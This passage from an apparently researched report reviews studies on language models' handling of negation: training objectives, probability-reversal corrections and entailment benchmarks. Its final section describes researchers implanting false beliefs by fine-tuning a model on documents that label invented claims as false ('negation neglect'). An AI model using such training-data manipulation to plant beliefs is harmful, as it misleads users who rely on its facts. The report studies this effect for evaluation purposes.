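The model improved substantially on RTE, but on SNLI it still did worse than always giving the most common label. A developer who had run only the fill-in-the-blank test would have reported that errors on its largest set had nearly halved, and shipped a model that still mislabels most negated SNLI pairs.

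Hosseini and colleagues suspect that training on the much larger SNLI and MNLI datasets made the model forget what it had learned about negation. To prevent this, they mixed the two losses into the MNLI training. Accuracy on negated pairs was 60.20%, compared with 62.00% when they mixed in only ordinary word prediction. Forgetting may still be part of the cause, but the result fits at least as well with the explanation that the unlikelihood loss changes which word the model writes in a blank without teaching it which label to give.

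Training a model not to copy a word can also leave it without a sensible answer. Yoon and colleagues found that unlikelihood training nearly eliminated repeated answers, but more than 40% of the new answers were of the wrong type. Their own objective avoided this problem.

### Predicting a negation in the next sentence

Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks that need no human labels. In one, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. For example, the right answer is yes if "The weather report showed sunny skies" is followed by "But it didn't stay that way". In the other, the model is given two sentences and predicts whether the second follows the first in the text. Half the time it doesn't, because a program has added or removed a "not", "n't" or "never". For example, the sentence after "The computer screen stayed blank" is "It didn't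 display any images", and the altered version is "It displayed some images".

The program both adds and removes negations. If it only added them, every inserted "not" would mark a wrong continuation, and the model could do well by looking for the word. Rezaei and Blanco tried the add-only version on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation, with three rewrites of each passage, one of which removes the negation. On the passages with the negation removed, BERT-large scored 47.8% before this training, 42.5% after training with added negations only, and 52.7% after training with both.

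The second task helped more than the first. The next table shows how it changed accuracy on the negated entailment pairs, split by the position of the "not".

| Model and dataset | Premise only | Hypothesis only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, RTE, before | 55.6% | 40.2% | 62.4% |
| BERT-base, RTE, after | 77.2% | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| BERT-large, RTE, before | 57.0% | 40.8% | 62.4% |
| BERT-large, RTE, after | 80.2% | 91.0% | 65.6% |
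| BERT-base, SNLI, before | 32.6% | 58.8% | 41.8% |
| BERT-base, SNLI, after | 43.2% | 61.0% | 38.0% |

After the training, accuracy on RTE rose by 22 to 50 points on pairs where one sentence contains "not", but by only three to five points on pairs where both do. A model that had learned to answer "not entailed" whenever exactly one sentence is negated would improve in much the same way, because most such pairs probably aren't entailments. On SNLI, BERT-base got worse on pairs with two negations. Accuracy on ordinary RTE pairs hardly changed, so the training did no general damage, but only recall for each label could show how much of the gain comes from better handling of negation rather than from this shortcut.

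In Rezaei and Blanco's fill-in-the-blank tests, a model makes an error when it gives the word that the negation rules out. Training on both tasks at once cut RoBERTa-large's error rate on the largest set of negated facts from 14.32% to 0.78%, but its accuracy on the affirmative versions of those facts also fell, from 15.48% to 3.68%. The model may make fewer errors partly because it has forgotten the facts. Rezaei and Blanco point out that random answers would be enough for an error rate of zero, and they treat the measure only as a sanity check.

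The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. On the negated RTE pairs, BERT-base started at 65.47% in Hosseini and colleagues' study and at 52.7% in Rezaei and Blanco's, and it reached about 74.5% in both. The gain was nine points in the first study and 22 in the second. Differences in model version or training settings may explain the gap between the starting scores, so anyone who retests should train their own baseline without the negation training, using the same settings and several random seeds.

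Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, repeated the training with 214 forms of negation, from "not" and "no longer" to words like "uncomfortable", and also trained small Llama and Qwen models. On CondaQA, RoBERTa-large rose from 54.1% to 68.0% after training on words with negative prefixes and suffixes, and to 65.2% after training on single words such as "not". But Rezaei and Blanco had measured 64.9% for RoBERTa-large before any extra training, and from that baseline the gain to 68.0% would be about three points.

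Tan and Blanco included a control that every such study needs, giving the models the same amount of extra training on affirmative sentences only, with no negation in the task. This lowered most models' scores, so they conclude that the gains come from learning about negation. For RoBERTa-large on CondaQA, though, the control alone reached 63.9%, about 70% of the way to the best result.

The extra training on negation barely changed the results on entailment. Tan and Blanco tested this with the pairs from Geiger and colleagues in which "not" reverses the direction of entailment. After the extra training and then the usual training on SNLI, the two older models scored as follows, where guessing gets 50%.

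| Extra training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Prefixes and suffixes | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Single words | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Phrases | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| All three | 19.5% | 4.5% |

Tan and Blanco describe the rise in accuracy from 6.0% to 21.5% as a gain of 258%, but the model still gets nearly four in five pairs wrong. Training directly on negated pairs from the benchmark raised accuracy above 99%, much as adding examples with changed names had fixed BERT's confusion of names. The models could therefore learn the pattern, but training them to predict the next sentence didn't teach it.

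Neither pair of researchers tested changed names, so it is unknown whether the training made the models better or worse at telling Ana from Marta.

### Reversing the model's ranking

A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its output. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) starts from the rule that if a claim has probability *p*, its denial must have probability 1 − *p*. A language model spreads its probability over everything it could write, so "Ana was born in Lisbon" and "Ana was not born in Lisbon" each get a tiny share, and the two don't add up to 1. Asher and Bhar conclude that such a model must sometimes contradict itself. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model's probability of writing a sentence doesn't measure its confidence that the sentence is true. A model can be certain where Ana was born and still rarely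 write about it.

The correction doesn't depend on that argument. For a negated blank, the method removes the "not", takes the model's top five answers, and replaces each probability *p* with 1 − *p*. Suppose the candidates for "The capital of France is ____" are Paris (0.8), Toulouse (0.15) and Marseille (0.05). For "The capital of France is not ____", the values become 0.2, 0.85 and 0.95, so the method picks Marseille. The new values can add up to 2 because more than one of these cities is not the capital.

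On 2,926 pairs of sentences, RoBERTa-large had given the same answer with and without "not" 1,038 times and BERT-large 970 times. With the correction, neither model did so. The procedure guarantees this result by always moving the top answer to the bottom of the five candidates, so the result doesn't show whether the model understands "not". The correction always picks the weakest of the five candidates, and 162 of BERT-large's completions made no sense, compared with six of RoBERTa-large's. If the model wrongly ranks the true answer fifth, the correction will pick the one word that makes the negated sentence false.

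For entailment, the model labels only affirmative sentence pairs, and rules then derive the labels for negated pairs. If the hypothesis is negated, the rules swap entailment and contradiction. If the premise is negated, the model must also judge the affirmative pair in the reverse direction, because being in Lisbon entails being in Portugal but not vice versa. With the three SNLI labels, the rules raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 43% to 72% on negated pairs, and from about 12% to 67% on pairs with a negated premise. On RTE, overall accuracy rose from 71% to 80%. Given correct labels for the affirmative pairs, the rules reached 96% on SNLI and 94% on RTE, so most remaining errors came from the model's affirmative labels.

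These gains have several costs:

- Somebody has to mark which part of each premise the "not" covers. Asher and Bhar did this by hand, and skipping it cost 11 points on RTE.
- They changed labels or rewrote sentences in the SNLI pairs where "not" did not deny the whole hypothesis, so their scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.
- With only two answers, the rules miss some entailments. "Ana was born in Porto" and "Marta was born in Lisbon" are both "not entailed" by the usual premise, yet the denial of the first is entailed and the denial of the second isn't.

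The rules also pass on any mistake about names. If a model labels "Marta was born in Lisbon" as entailed by the premise about Ana, the rules will label "Marta was not born in Lisbon" a contradiction.

### Learning a claim from a text that denies it

Training a model on negated text can lead it to affirm the claims that the text negates, a separate problem from misreading a "not" in the prompt. In 2026, researchers invented six false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that describe them as true. Before and after each document, they added warnings of several sentences that the story was made up. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B affirmed the claims in 88.6% of its answers to questions about them after fine-tuning on these documents, up from 2.5% before fine-tuning. When the documents had no warnings, the figure was 92.4%. Placing a warning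 around every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference, and a smaller Qwen model also came to affirm claims labelled as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true.

The researchers call this *negation neglect*. When they put the same documents in the prompt instead of the training data, the model affirmed the claims only 15.3% of the time, so the problem isn't a failure to read the warnings. A model could therefore pass every test that puts the premise and the "not" in the prompt, and still pick up false beliefs from training text that denies them.

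The position of the negation matters. When it was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the belief rate was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. Stating the correct facts next to the warnings lowered the rate only partly, to 39.9%.

Part of the explanation is that a model can fit such documents equally well whether or not it believes them. In one experiment, the researchers also trained a model to deny the claim in conversation, and it predicted new documents as accurately as a model that believed the claim. When they stopped the extra training and continued with the documents alone, the model believed the claim again. They leave open why training favours believing the claim. They trained each model on many documents about a single claim, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary pretraining, after which models correctly describe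 Harry Potter as fictional.

The safest way to train a model on negation is to write "Ana was not born in Porto" rather than "The following is false: Ana was born in Porto", because the model may learn the false claim in the second form as fact. An entailment dataset comes close to the second form, since it prints a false hypothesis and then marks it "contradiction". The risk is probably small when thousands of invented people appear once each, and larger when the same famous person appears in hundreds of pairs. The retest should therefore include questions about the people in the training data, asked in a new conversation without a premise.

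Those questions need more than one format. The 7% came from an invented character, Brennan Holloway, whom the documents repeatedly described as *not* a dentist. In open answers, the trained model denied that he was a dentist, but it still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. The researchers attributed this to an association between the name and the word. When they stopped the model from learning to predict words related to dentistry, the rate dropped to 1.6%.
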